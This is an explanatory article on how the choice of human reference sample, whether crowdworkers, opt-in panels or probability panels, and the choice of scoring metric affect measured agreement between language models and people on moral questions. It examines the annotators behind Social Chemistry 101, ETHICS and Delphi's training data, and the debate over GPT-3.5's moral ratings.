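# Crowdworker samples and representative population samples as references for the values of language models

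## Survey samples and how a model's agreement with people is scored

Researchers often want to know how far language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, agree with people on moral questions. They usually ask a model and a group of people, called the reference sample, the same questions and compute how closely the two sets of answers match. The sample may be a few graduate students, several hundred paid volunteers from a website, or thousands of adults chosen at random by a polling organisation. A model that agrees with one group may not agree with another, so readers of these scores need to know how each group was recruited and how the scores are calculated from its answers.

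### Populations, samples and weights

A population is the whole group a researcher wants to describe, such as all adults living in the United States. A sample is the part of that group that answers. Cornesse and Maslovskaya (2023), in *Nonprobability Online Samples*, use a university to illustrate two ways of getting a sample. A researcher who has every student's email address can invite students chosen at random, or can advertise on the university's website and take whoever replies. With random selection, every student has a known chance of being invited, so the researcher can use probability theory to relate the sample to the student body. With the advertisement, nobody knows each student's chance of being included, and students who never open the page have no chance at all.

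A convenience sample consists of volunteers who were easy to recruit, and an opt-in sample consists of volunteers who signed up online. Crowdworkers, who are paid per task on an online platform, are the opt-in participants who matter most for research on language models.

Quotas are one of two common ways to make a sample of volunteers look more like the population. If a tenth of the population is unemployed, the researcher keeps recruiting until a tenth of the sample is unemployed too, and does the same for age, sex or region. The resulting sample matches the population on these quota variables, and sellers often call it "representative". Treating it as representative of opinions about abortion, for example, assumes that the quota variables predict those opinions well enough, which Cornesse and Maslovskaya call a much stronger assumption than random sampling requires.

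The other is weighting, which is done after the answers are collected. Suppose adults under 30 make up 20% of the population but only 10% of the respondents. The analyst counts each young respondent twice and each older one about 0.9 times, which restores the right proportions. Weighting can't correct for a group with no respondents, because there are no answers to count more heavily.

### How a person comes to be in a study

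Amazon ran Mechanical Turk (MTurk) from 2005 until September 30, 2026, the closing date given in its notice to users. Researchers still use data collected there, so how it recruited workers still matters. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, people who wanted to work on the site requested an account, gave their name and country of residence, and had to pass an identity check. They then chose from a list of open tasks. According to Pew Research Center's *What is Mechanical Turk?* (2016), a "requester" posted each task with instructions, a price and any qualifications that workers needed, and workers took the places first come, first served. In the week that Pew examined, 61% of tasks paid ten cents or less. The requester approved or rejected the finished work and paid for what was approved. An MTurk sample therefore consisted of people who had joined the site, happened to be looking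 while the task was open, and thought it worth the money.

Prolific, a company that sells access to research participants, controls who can join more tightly. Newcomers go onto a waiting list, and the company invites them according to which kinds of people researchers currently want, as Prolific explains in *What is the sign-up waitlist?*. The wait can last from hours to months. For American and British studies, researchers can also order a quota-matched sample. Prolific says the standard version matches the national population on age, sex and ethnicity, while a political version replaces ethnicity with party affiliation. There is no quota for education, although the company plans to add one. The oldest age bracket is "55+", so a sample could fill its quota of older people without including anyone over 70. In the smallest permitted sample, 300 people, a single participant may represent a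 whole subgroup. Prolific also points out that every participant is a Prolific user, whatever quotas are applied.

Student pools are easier to set up. Psychology departments commonly give undergraduates course credit for taking part in studies, so everyone in the pool attends the same university, and often studies the same subject. Other researchers ask the people around them. For *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), 39 participants, mainly doctoral students in computer science and psychology, rated how wrong various acts were. Some acts came from an established set of short scenarios and others from a set that a model had written. The ratings were used to check whether people judged the two sets similarly. Students may well suffice for that, but they would be a poor basis for a claim about what the public thinks.

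Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, maintains a probability panel, a group of randomly invited people who take surveys regularly. Nobody can volunteer for it. According to *The American Trends Panel*, Pew draws addresses at random from the postal service's list of homes and asks the adult with the next birthday in each household to complete a survey, which ends with an invitation to join. The panel has about 10,000 members. They answer online or by telephone, so people without internet access can take part, and Pew pays them for each survey.

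Random selection determines who receives the letter, but most people who receive it never join. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports the rates for a survey in August 2026. Of the people whom Pew approached over the years, 12% answered the recruitment survey. Of those whom Pew then invited onto the panel, 74% agreed, and 40% of these were still active when the August survey began. Of the active members in that survey's sample, 92% took part. Multiplied together, these rates come to about 3%, or roughly 33 respondents for every thousand people approached at random. A casual reader will notice the 92%, but taken alone it greatly overstates participation.

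Pew tries to correct for the loss by weighting. It weighted the August survey by age, sex, education, race, birthplace, region, volunteering, internet use, religion, party, and whether and how people voted in 2024. The list is much longer than Prolific's three quotas, and it includes several habits and allegiances that plausibly go with moral views.

### Who is asked, who answers and how carefully

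Researchers' choice of whom to survey can introduce coverage error, which occurs when some people in the population have no chance of being selected. Pew's postal list covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. A crowdwork platform leaves out far more people, because it can reach only those who have signed up. AAPOR's *Data Quality Metrics for Online Samples* (2023), a report from the American pollsters' professional association, lists self-selection and the exclusion of people without internet access as sources of coverage error.

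Even a perfectly drawn list of invitations can produce a survey with nonresponse bias. This happens if the 3% who end up in a Pew survey differ in their opinions from the 97% who do not, and the weights fail to correct for the difference. A bigger sample does not remove this bias, and the margin of error does not include it. Pew's margin for the August survey, plus or minus 1.6 percentage points among 5,166 people, covers only chance variation in who is sampled. Opt-in samples recruited through advertisements have no list of invited people, so nobody can work out what share declined or how they differed from those who accepted. Cornesse and Maslovskaya note that coverage and nonresponse error can be quantified separately only for probability samples.

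The third source of error is carelessness. People who earn a few cents per task gain by finishing quickly. One sign of carelessness that survey researchers look for is straight-lining, or giving the same answer to every question in a grid. Cornesse and Maslovskaya report a German comparison in which two probability panels and eight opt-in panels received identical questionnaires. Every opt-in panel had significantly more straight-lining than the probability panels, but opt-in participants did not skip more questions or choose the middle option more often, so the evidence on quality is mixed. The worst cases are bogus respondents, who make little or no effort to answer truthfully and often say yes to everything. Pew removed three people from its August survey for suspicious answering patterns. Prolific reports using more than 110 checks on response quality, including some for answers written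 by a language model.

These errors call for different remedies. Quotas and weights adjust the mix of people in a sample, but they don't correct careless answers. If a 25-year-old clicks at random and people of that age are underrepresented in the sample, weighting will make those random answers count more.

### Majority labels, correlations and distances

Researchers score a model's agreement with a reference sample in three main ways, which differ in how much the score reflects disagreement within the sample.

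The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which the model gives the same answer as most of the people. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 500 short moral cases. Three people from a pool of five judged each case, and their majority verdict became the label. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the label on 88% to 89% of the cases. The paper treats the majority label as a practical point of comparison and "not as moral ground truth", which is sensible when the reference sample is five people.

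A majority label discards the size of the majority, so a 51% verdict counts as much as a unanimous one. *Fair Like Us?* (2026), a study of judgments about dividing resources, gives an example. Suppose three of four people accept an offer and a model accepts it every time. The model scores 100% for matching the most common human answer, but it matches the individual people only 75% of the time. The models in that study scored between 55% and 67% on the individual measure. Changing the reference sample can therefore leave the majority label unchanged despite a large difference in opinion, or reverse it because of a small one. If 90% of one group and 55% of another call an act acceptable, both groups produce the same label, but groups at 51% and 49% produce opposite labels.

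When people rate acts on a scale, such as from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong", researchers usually take the sample's average rating of each scenario, called the item mean, and correlate these averages with the model's ratings. The correlation is 1 when the two sets of ratings rise together in a straight line, and near 0 when they have no linear relation. It ignores overall severity, so if one sample judges every act a full point more harshly than another, a model will correlate equally well with both. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern. Models ranked the different kinds of moral violation much as people did, but on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than the human sample, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely.

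The correlation also depends on the items and their wording. A list that runs from murder to holding a door open will produce a high correlation with almost any reference sample, since hardly anyone disagrees about the order. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), human and model ratings of moral scenarios were nearly identical for the original texts, but the correlation became considerably weaker once the researchers reworded them.

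The third measure keeps the whole spread of answers. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, introduced it to compare language models with members of Pew's panel. For each question they took the share of people who chose each option, using the survey's weights, and the probability that the model gave to each option. The opinion alignment score is then:

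score = average over all questions of [ 1 − W ÷ (N − 1) ]

N is the number of answer options, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the people's spread of answers and the model's. With the options in a row, this distance is the smallest amount of movement that would turn the people's spread into the model's. Moving all the answers by one option counts as 1, and moving half of them by one option counts as 0.5. The largest possible distance, from one end of the row to the other, is N − 1, so dividing by that number keeps the score between 0 and 1.

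Survey answers usually have an order, so the score depends on how far apart the answers are. Suppose everybody in the sample picks "a great deal" on a four-point scale that ends in "not at all". A model that always picks the next answer, "a fair amount", is one step away and scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A model that always picks "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0. A measure that ignored the order would give both models the same score. Refusals have no place in the order, so Santurkar and colleagues leave them out and compare them separately.

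*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) later used the formula unchanged, and *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, reported it alongside two other distance measures.

### One model, two scores

When a question has only two options, N − 1 equals 1, so the distance is the gap between the model's share and people's share for either option, and the score is 1 minus that gap. In an invented example, a model answers "acceptable" 70% of the time when asked whether some act is acceptable. In a sample of crowdworkers, 68% say "acceptable", so the gap is 0.02 and the model scores 0.98. In the population as a whole, 52% say "acceptable", so the gap is 0.18 and the same model scores 0.82.

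The majority measure would not show the difference, because both groups lean towards "acceptable" and the model matches both. The alignment score does show it, and the difference can be large enough to reorder a ranking. A second model that answers "acceptable" half the time would score 0.82 against the crowd and 0.98 against the population, so which model was the better match would depend on which group the researcher asked.

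Swapping one sample for another can change a model's score by no more than the distance between the two samples. The crowd and the population in the example are 0.16 apart, and swapping them changed the first model's score by exactly 0.16. The limit holds because these distances work like distances on a map. If two towns are ten miles apart, their distances from a third town differ by at most ten miles. The change can also be smaller than the limit. For example, a model at 60% would score 0.92 against both groups. The distance between two samples on a set of questions therefore limits how much the swap can change any model's average score on those questions.

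Real gaps between models and people can be larger than the ones in this example. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used the same two-option arithmetic on 1,618 everyday dilemmas. Its best single models missed the human share by 0.25 on average, which corresponds to a score of 0.75. The human judgments came from self-selected commenters on a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly, so the 0.75 measures agreement with that forum.

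### Testing a sample when opinions have no true value

The example assumed that 52% of the population found the act acceptable, but in practice nobody knows that number. Officials count votes, and large government surveys record how many people smoke, but there is no official figure for the share of adults who think it acceptable to lie to spare a friend's feelings. Researchers therefore test a sample on questions with a known population figure and infer from the result how far to trust it on the rest. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* used 28 such figures on voting, health, work and family life. For example, if 47% of voters chose Donald Trump in 2020 and a survey puts the share at 42%, the error is minus 5 percentage points. Pew runs its own panel, so it has an interest in the result, and it acknowledges that the official figures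 are only the best available approximations.

Probability samples usually do better on tests of this kind. Cornesse and Maslovskaya summarise a review of 37 studies from nine countries, of which 23 found probability samples more accurate and 14 did not.

A sample that misrepresents a population on known facts may still represent its moral opinions accurately, and the reverse is also possible. Cornesse and Maslovskaya give the example of a sample with too many married people, which does not bias a study of attitudes to vaccination if marriage is unrelated to those attitudes. By the same reasoning, a sample with the right proportion of married people may still misrepresent attitudes to vaccination. Factual errors are stronger evidence of a problem with the moral answers when they come from careless answering. Someone who says yes to every question about health and work will probably say yes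 to the moral questions as well, so a high rate of false answers on checkable items is good reason to doubt the others.

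## Who labelled Social Chemistry 101, ETHICS and the Delphi training data

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers published several large collections of moral judgments for training and testing language models. The labels, which record whether an act is right or wrong, came mostly from workers on Mechanical Turk. A model that scores well on one of these collections agrees with those workers, so it matters who they were and what the researchers asked them to do.

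### Social Chemistry 101 and its 137 workers

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) is based on 104,000 one-sentence descriptions of everyday situations. About 30,000 were titles of posts on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", 32,000 were titles from a forum for confessions, and the rest came from short stories and an advice column. Russo and colleagues (2025) also used dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?" to test models.

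For Social Chemistry 101, workers read a situation and wrote one to five "rules of thumb" that it brought to mind, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Only 137 people took part, after a paid qualification test and a trial period in which the researchers checked every rule by hand. They wrote 292,000 rules, an average of about 2,100 each. Of these workers, 89% were white and 7% Black, 55% were women, and 44% had a bachelor's degree. Two thirds were under 40, and 94% had lived in the United States for ten years or more.

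Another worker usually classified the finished rule, recording whether the act was good or bad, how much cultural pressure surrounded it and whether it was legal. For the good-or-bad label, workers had to copy the rule's verdict even if they disagreed with it. They could express doubt only in a separate label, where they estimated what share of people would agree, from almost no one to more than 90%. The verdicts in Social Chemistry are therefore usually the opinions of the workers who wrote the rules, and the figures for public agreement are other workers' guesses.

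To find out whether workers' backgrounds affected the labels, Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers classify each of 400 rules. They then estimated how each worker characteristic related to the ratings, holding the others constant. The coefficients below show how much a rating changed when a characteristic rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between workers. A dash means the result was not statistically significant.

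| Characteristic | Estimated agreement with the rule | Estimated agreement with the verdict on the act | Cultural pressure | Good-or-bad verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 0.070 | 0.104 | – | – |
| Living in a more urban area | 0.065 | 0.085 | – | – |
| More education | 0.022 | 0.037 | – | 0.025 |
| Living in a more Democratic state | 0.052 | 0.075 | 0.023 | – |
| Larger household | 0.059 | 0.080 | – | – |
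| Higher income | −0.027 | – | – | – |
| Higher social class | – | – | – | – |
| Greater age | – | – | – | – |

Women, city dwellers and workers in Democratic states tended to think that more people would agree. The effects are small, with the largest about a tenth of a step on a five-step scale, or a tenth of a standard deviation if the researchers standardised the ratings too. Forbes and colleagues also write that women and younger workers gave more favourable verdicts, but their table shows no significant effect of sex or age on the verdicts. They write that workers with higher incomes gave higher estimates of agreement, but the only significant coefficient for income is negative.

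These results are weak evidence that background hardly matters to moral judgment. Workers who followed the instructions were recording other people's judgments, so the last column should be nearly empty whatever the workers themselves believed. The analysis also covers only differences within the pool. Since 85% of the workers were between 21 and 49, the lack of an age effect is no evidence about people in their seventies. The table has no row for race or religion, and it measures politics by how a worker's state voted.

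### Political leanings in the Moral Integrity Corpus

*The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to chatbots and asked its workers directly about politics. The researchers collected 38,000 chatbot replies to questions from Reddit. For each reply, three workers independently wrote a rule of thumb that explained what was right or wrong with it. The researchers kept rules that conflicted. For example, "It is bad to use harmful substances" and "It's okay to try recreational drugs" both apply to a reply that describes smoking marijuana to relax.

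The pool consisted of 186 workers in the United States. A quarter of them leaned conservative and wrote 22% of the annotations. Ziems and colleagues call the pool "primarily liberal". If the researchers assigned workers to replies at random, about 47% of replies (0.78 × 0.78 × 0.78) would have no conservative among the workers who wrote their three rules.

Workers also completed a questionnaire on moral foundations, a theory that sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Liberal workers put more weight on care and fairness than on the other concerns, while conservative workers weighted all of them more evenly. A political imbalance among workers is therefore likely to affect which rules they think of, as well as whether they approve of an act. Because Ziems and colleagues recorded each worker's leaning, an analyst can at least give the conservative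 annotations more weight. Social Chemistry has no record of individual workers' politics, so its annotations can't be reweighted in this way.

### How ETHICS selected clear-cut cases

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) tried to keep disputed cases out of ETHICS, the benchmark they introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It has more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality. In the commonsense part, a model has to classify scenarios by whether the narrator did something clearly wrong.

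English-speaking MTurk workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote the short commonsense scenarios in ETHICS. Each worker described one act that was clearly wrong and one that was not clearly wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Five other workers then labelled each scenario, and the researchers kept it if at least four agreed. Longer scenarios came from the forum "Am I the Asshole?", with its users' votes as labels. The researchers kept a post only if it had at least 100 votes and 95% of them agreed, and they removed highly political or sexual posts. They published no breakdown of the workers by age, race or politics.

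The four-out-of-five rule removes many disputed scenarios, but not all of them. If p is the share of the pool that considers a scenario wrong, the chance that at least four of five randomly chosen workers agree, in either direction, is:

chance of keeping the scenario = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + (1 − p)⁵ + 5(1 − p)⁴p

A scenario's chance of being kept is about 98% when 95% of the pool agrees, 65% when the pool divides 75 to 25, and still 37.5% when it divides evenly. Suppose a quarter of the workers are religious conservatives who think an act is wrong, and everyone else thinks it acceptable. The scenario has a 35% chance of being dropped, which removes an item on which the two groups disagree. If it is kept, its label will almost certainly be "not wrong", which omits the conservatives' view. Groups missing from the pool have even less influence, since their disagreement can neither remove a scenario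 nor change its label.

Hendrycks and colleagues checked the labels against one outside group by having ten English-speaking MTurk workers in India label each short commonsense scenario in the test set. They took the majority vote, breaking ties at random, and the result matched the original label 93.9% of the time. In the main text, Hendrycks and colleagues take the remaining 6.1% as a sign of some disagreement between cultures, but in the appendix they suspect that many of the mismatches come from unfamiliar idioms and other misunderstandings.

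The check cannot show which explanation is right because it has no American comparison group. Ten new American workers would also have missed some of the labels, and only the Indian workers' errors in excess of that rate could count as a difference between countries. The majority vote also hides any disagreement among the Indian workers. Above all, the Indian workers saw only scenarios on which workers in the English-speaking West had already agreed. The 93.9% agreement suggests that Indian workers who use MTurk in English judge obvious wrongs, such as kicking a dog, much as the Western workers do. It cannot show how the two groups would compare on mercy killing or on the scenarios that the filter removed.

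### From five datasets to 1.7 million judgments

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained Delphi, a language model that outputs moral verdicts on short descriptions of acts. Its training data, which they call the Commonsense Norm Bank, combines Social Chemistry and part of ETHICS with three other datasets. Moral Stories consists of short narratives in which a character follows or breaks a norm. SCRUPLES supplied pairs of acts for which workers had chosen the less ethical one. The Social Bias Inference Corpus contains social media posts that workers had rated for offensiveness.

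In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) list the available demographics of the original annotators for the five sources of Delphi's training data in an appendix table. They found figures for only three of the sources, and none for ETHICS or SCRUPLES. The annotators' political leanings were not available for any of the five.

| Source | Examples in the Norm Bank | Share | Reported about the workers |
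|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | 1,449,134 | 87% | 89% white, 66% under 40, 80% with some college |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | 9% | 77% white, 56% under 40, 89% with some college |
| SCRUPLES | 28,296 | 2% | nothing |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 28,242 | 2% | 82% white, average age 36 |
| ETHICS | 20,948 | 1% | nothing |

Thus 87% of the examples come from the judgments of the 137 Social Chemistry workers. Moral Stories also took its norms from Social Chemistry, so 95% of the examples depend on these workers in some way. The total of 1.7 million examples overstates how many judgments people made, because Jiang and colleagues presented the same act as a statement and as a question, with and without its situation, and created a false version of each rule by reversing its verdict. These variants teach a model to handle different wordings but add no new opinions. Having more examples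 does not correct for who supplied them, just as a larger sample does not correct for nonresponse bias in a survey.

The merger also discarded information about disagreement. In one mode, Delphi was trained to indicate whether "general society" agrees with a moral statement. The correct answer was "yes" for a rule that a worker had written and "no" for the reversed version. Jiang and colleagues do not list the workers' estimates of public agreement among the parts of Social Chemistry used for training. A rule that its annotator expected to divide the public evenly therefore received the same "yes" as one that nobody would dispute.

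Delphi gave the correct answer on 92.8% of unseen examples from the Norm Bank. The test examples came from the same collection as the training examples, so the figure mainly measures how well the model predicts the verdicts of this small pool.

### The dispute over diversity

The first version of the Delphi paper presented the Norm Bank as a diverse collection, gathered from people "regardless of age, gender, or sociocultural background". Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, counted 16 uses of the word "diverse" and found no evidence that the workers varied in these characteristics. Where the source papers reported demographics, the annotators were overwhelmingly white and lived in the United States. Talat and colleagues accept that five datasets built for different purposes contain varied texts, but deny that merging them makes the moral views in them varied.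 They add that even a demographically mixed pool of annotators would be an imperfect guide to the variety of moral views.

In the later version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues concede that the Norm Bank represents the values of the crowdworkers, and that a model trained on it is open to their "shared prejudices and pervasive biases". Their remedy comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed deriving moral principles from many people's judgments and later added that principles of justice should correct those judgments. Jiang and colleagues included the Social Bias Inference Corpus partly as such a correction, to counteract racism and sexism. They also cite research in experimental philosophy that found people's intuitions about philosophical cases to be surprisingly stable across demographic groups.

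The concession is sound, but it weakens another claim in the same footnote, that the Norm Bank is "representative of people's morality and ethics". The workers were not a sample of any defined population, and Jiang and colleagues did not compare the workers' verdicts with those of any broader sample. It would matter less who did the labelling if the research on stable intuitions extended to everyday norms. That would still need checking on the norms in question, and the Indian relabelling of ETHICS covered only the easy ones.

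Talat and colleagues also raise an objection that better sampling would not answer. They argue that averaging many guesses works for the weight of an ox because the ox has a true weight, whereas a majority's moral opinion can be wrong. Their example is prejudice against Roma people in Europe. A probability sample would show more accurately how common such a prejudice is, but it would give no reason to adopt it. This objection applies to using Delphi's outputs as moral guidance, but has less force against using a sample to describe what people think, which Jiang and colleagues say was their aim.

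Fraser and colleagues looked for the annotators' influence in Delphi's outputs by adapting three psychological questionnaires into statements that Delphi could classify. The outputs gave more weight to personal autonomy than to religion and community, and more to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity. They also favoured treating everyone's welfare equally and were against harming one person for the greater good. Fraser and colleagues conclude that this pattern resembles the morality of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, who probably supplied most of the labels.

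The match is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the workers' politics caused it. Fraser and colleagues had to infer those politics from studies of MTurk in general, and they had no model trained on labels from older or more conservative people to compare with Delphi. Some of Delphi's outputs also don't fit this explanation. People whose morality centres on autonomy tend to excuse acts that are disgusting but harmless, such as a family eating its dead dog, yet Delphi classified all five such cases as wrong. It also classified 11 of 16 breaches of convention as wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad, although people aged 18 to 40 had rated these breaches at only 0.2 on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4. Delphi's verdicts here seem to differ from those of its likely annotators as well as from everyone else's.

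### Which labels a different pool would change

A new pool of annotators reverses a majority label only if it moves the share who consider the act wrong across 50%. The size of the shift depends on how much the pool's make-up changes and how far apart the groups are. In an invented example, 35% of liberals and 75% of conservatives consider an act wrong. If a quarter of the pool is conservative, 45% of the pool considers the act wrong and the label is "not wrong". If half is conservative, the figure is 55% and the label becomes "wrong". The conservative share rose by 25 points and the groups are 40 points apart, so opinion moved by 0.25 × 40, or 10 points. Even with a gap that wide, the label would change only for acts within 10 points of an even split.

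Most labels in ETHICS would probably stay the same with another American pool, because the selection favoured scenarios far from an even split. Hendrycks and colleagues also collected about 1,000 Reddit posts on which voters were split between 40% and 60%. A new pool would most easily reverse the verdicts on these posts, but the researchers gave them no right-or-wrong label and used them only to test whether models could detect disagreement.

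Social Chemistry depends more on who was recruited, because a single worker's rule usually settles the verdict without a majority vote. If a pool divides 70 to 30 over an act, about three in ten workers would write the opposite rule, even with no change in recruitment. A pool with different politics or religion would change those proportions and would also write rules that the original workers never thought of. The rules most likely to differ are those about drugs, sex, religion and duties to family. According to one example answer in the workers' instructions, relatives may cut off someone who has committed serious crimes. People who put loyalty to family first might well have written the reverse. Forbes and colleagues note that the acceptability of greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek varies greatly between cultures.

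Abortion is the clearest case. The instructions for Social Chemistry use "It's okay to have an abortion" as their example of a statement that about half of people agree with. Fraser and colleagues cite media reports that an early version of Delphi responded to "Aborting a baby" with "It's murder" and a later version with "It's acceptable". They also cite a 2021 Pew poll in which 59% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39% wanted it to be illegal. The poll was about legality rather than morality, but a single verdict either way would misrepresent the views of a large part of the public.

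Social Chemistry 101 includes its workers' estimates of which rules would be controversial, so anyone who reuses the dataset can exclude those rules. This is only a partial safeguard, because the same 137 people made the estimates, and they would be most likely to miss a controversy where they agreed with one another and the rest of the country did not.

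## GPT-3.5 and the 464 moral scenarios

GPT-3.5 is a general-purpose OpenAI model from the family behind the first ChatGPT, but its ratings of everyday acts came closer to people's than Delphi's did. *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reported a correlation of .95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and human ratings. Much of the .95 comes from how a correlation works and from the mix of scenarios, so it doesn't show that the choice of human raters is unimportant.

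### Five papers with separate raters

The scenarios came from five psychology papers. One collected short descriptions of violations of moral foundations. The others covered employees' misbehaviour outside work, bad deeds that people read about repeatedly, characters in stories, and impressions of other people. The acts ranged from shouting at a waiter or taking another driver's parking space to rescuing a person from an oncoming car.

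Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate each act from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). They first gave it 16 scenarios from the paper on impressions as examples, then tested it on the remaining 464. They also checked that it had not simply memorised the scenarios.

Dillion and colleagues used the item means from the five papers as the human ratings, so the raters did not form a single reference sample, and the article does not describe them. The raters for the paper on moral foundations were 18- to 40-year-olds from an online panel. For the paper on impressions, Dillion and colleagues calculated separate correlations by gender and age group, and all were above .93. Men and women, and younger and older raters, therefore seem to have ranked those acts in much the same order. The check did not cover religion, education or politics, which are more likely to divide people on moral questions.

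Dillion and colleagues called their result "just one anecdote". They suggested that models may do well on such scenarios because the ratings depend on features easy to detect in a text, such as an intentional act, some damage and a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 did worse where intuitions compete. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not, and it rated killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Dillion and colleagues also warned that models are probably most accurate about Western English speakers.

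### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation doesn't measure overall severity, so it can be the same for two samples even if one judges more harshly than the other. For example, if a model's ratings exactly matched those of paid crowdworkers, and the population rated every act one point more favourably, the model's ratings would correlate perfectly with both.

| Act | Model | Crowd | Population |
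|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −3 | −2 |
| B | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first step in calculating a correlation is to subtract each column's average, which leaves −3, −1, 1 and 3 in all three columns. The model's correlation is therefore 1 with both the crowd and the population, but its average gap is 0 from the crowd's ratings and 1 from the population's. For example, the model rates act B as wrong, while the population rates it as neutral. The model's correlation with the population would also be 1 if the population's ratings were all half as extreme as the crowd's.

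A real change of sample would probably shift the average ratings of some acts more than others. That can lower the correlation between the model's ratings and the human averages, but not by much if the list of acts is long. Suppose the human averages for 464 acts have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the model's ratings differ from them by random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The correlation is then about .949. If the raters were replaced by a more religious group whose averages differed by 2 points on 20 acts and matched on the other 444, the correlation would drop only to about .940, provided the differences were unrelated to how severely people rate the acts. Yet 2 points is half the distance from neutral to the end of the scale, and the 20 acts could include every serious moral disagreement between the groups.

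The spread of the acts matters as well. If the model's errors are unrelated to the human averages, the correlation is:

r = s ÷ √(s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the human averages and e is that of the model's errors. With s = 3 and e = 1, the correlation r is .95. If the list contained only fairly serious wrongs, s might be 0.6, and the same errors would give an r of .51. Putting atrocities and kindnesses on one list raises the correlation without making the model more accurate.

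Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a test in which these effects appeared. Matthew Grizzard, whose earlier work had supplied some of the 464 scenarios, led the test, which compared two OpenAI models with 940 people on 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them on 52 of the 60. The models rated good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. One model used only nine different scores, compared with 57 among the human averages.

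A measure called the concordance correlation does react to a shift. Penn State's *Concordance Correlation Coefficient for Measuring Agreement* gives the formula:

concordance = 2 × covariance ÷ (variance of X + variance of Y + (average of X − average of Y)²)

In the four-act example, it is 1 for the crowd and about .9 for the population. The population value is still high, even though the model is a full point off on every act, because widely spaced acts produce large variances. The average error in scale points shows the problem more clearly.

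### Thirty scenarios with changed meanings

In 2025, *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* challenged the .95 correlation. The researchers took 30 of the scenarios and altered a few words, sometimes a single letter, to change their meaning. They recruited 400 Americans on Prolific, kept the 374 who passed an attention check, and randomly gave each either the original or the reworded list. Four models rated both lists: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Centaur, a version of Llama trained on people's answers in psychology experiments.

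| Original act | Change | People's average, before and after | GPT-4o-mini's average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | "shame" to "shave" | −2.94, 0.48 | −3.90, −3.82 |
| Closing an elevator door on an elderly neighbour | neighbour to mosquito | −2.36, 1.22 | −3.47, −3.28 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | wrongfully to rightfully | 2.60, −1.35 | 3.86, 3.81 |
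| Setting traps to kill stray cats | cats to rats | −2.78, 1.24 | −3.96, −1.59 |

The models' correlations with the human averages were .97 to .99 on the original items and .46 to .64 on the reworded items. Human averages moved by 2.20 points per item between the two versions, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.25 for Centaur.

A model could achieve a high correlation on the original items just by separating good acts from bad ones. In the published averages, people rated 14 acts at −1.96 or lower and 16 at 2.4 or higher, with none in between. A rule that gave all the bad acts one score and all the good acts another would correlate at .99 with these averages. The models' correlations were no higher, so they are no evidence that a model can tell a lesser wrong from a greater one.

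Part of the later drop has the same cause. Rewording pulled the human averages towards the middle and cut their standard deviation from 2.9 to 1.3. By the formula above, errors of 1 point would give a correlation of about .95 on the original items and .79 on the reworded ones. The actual correlations were well below .79, so the models must also have made larger errors.

The Prolific participants were a convenience sample, but this hardly weakens the main finding. The .99 correlation between GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the two lists doesn't involve human raters. On the beard and mosquito scenarios, the model's ratings were more than four points from the human average, and no plausible group of Americans would close that gap. The sample could matter more for the scenario about a campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners, where individual answers varied most.

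### The reply of 2026

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) replied in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* that many of the reworded items made little sense, including the elderly mosquito and a person who "rescued a tree from an injured kitten". They wrote their own variants of 72 original scenarios, changing the help or harm done, the victim's vulnerability or the person's intention, and had 727 people rate all 144 scenarios. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, the open-weight model Qwen-3-32B and an August 2025 version of GPT-5. The GPT-5 version was the newest model in the study and is now more than a year old.

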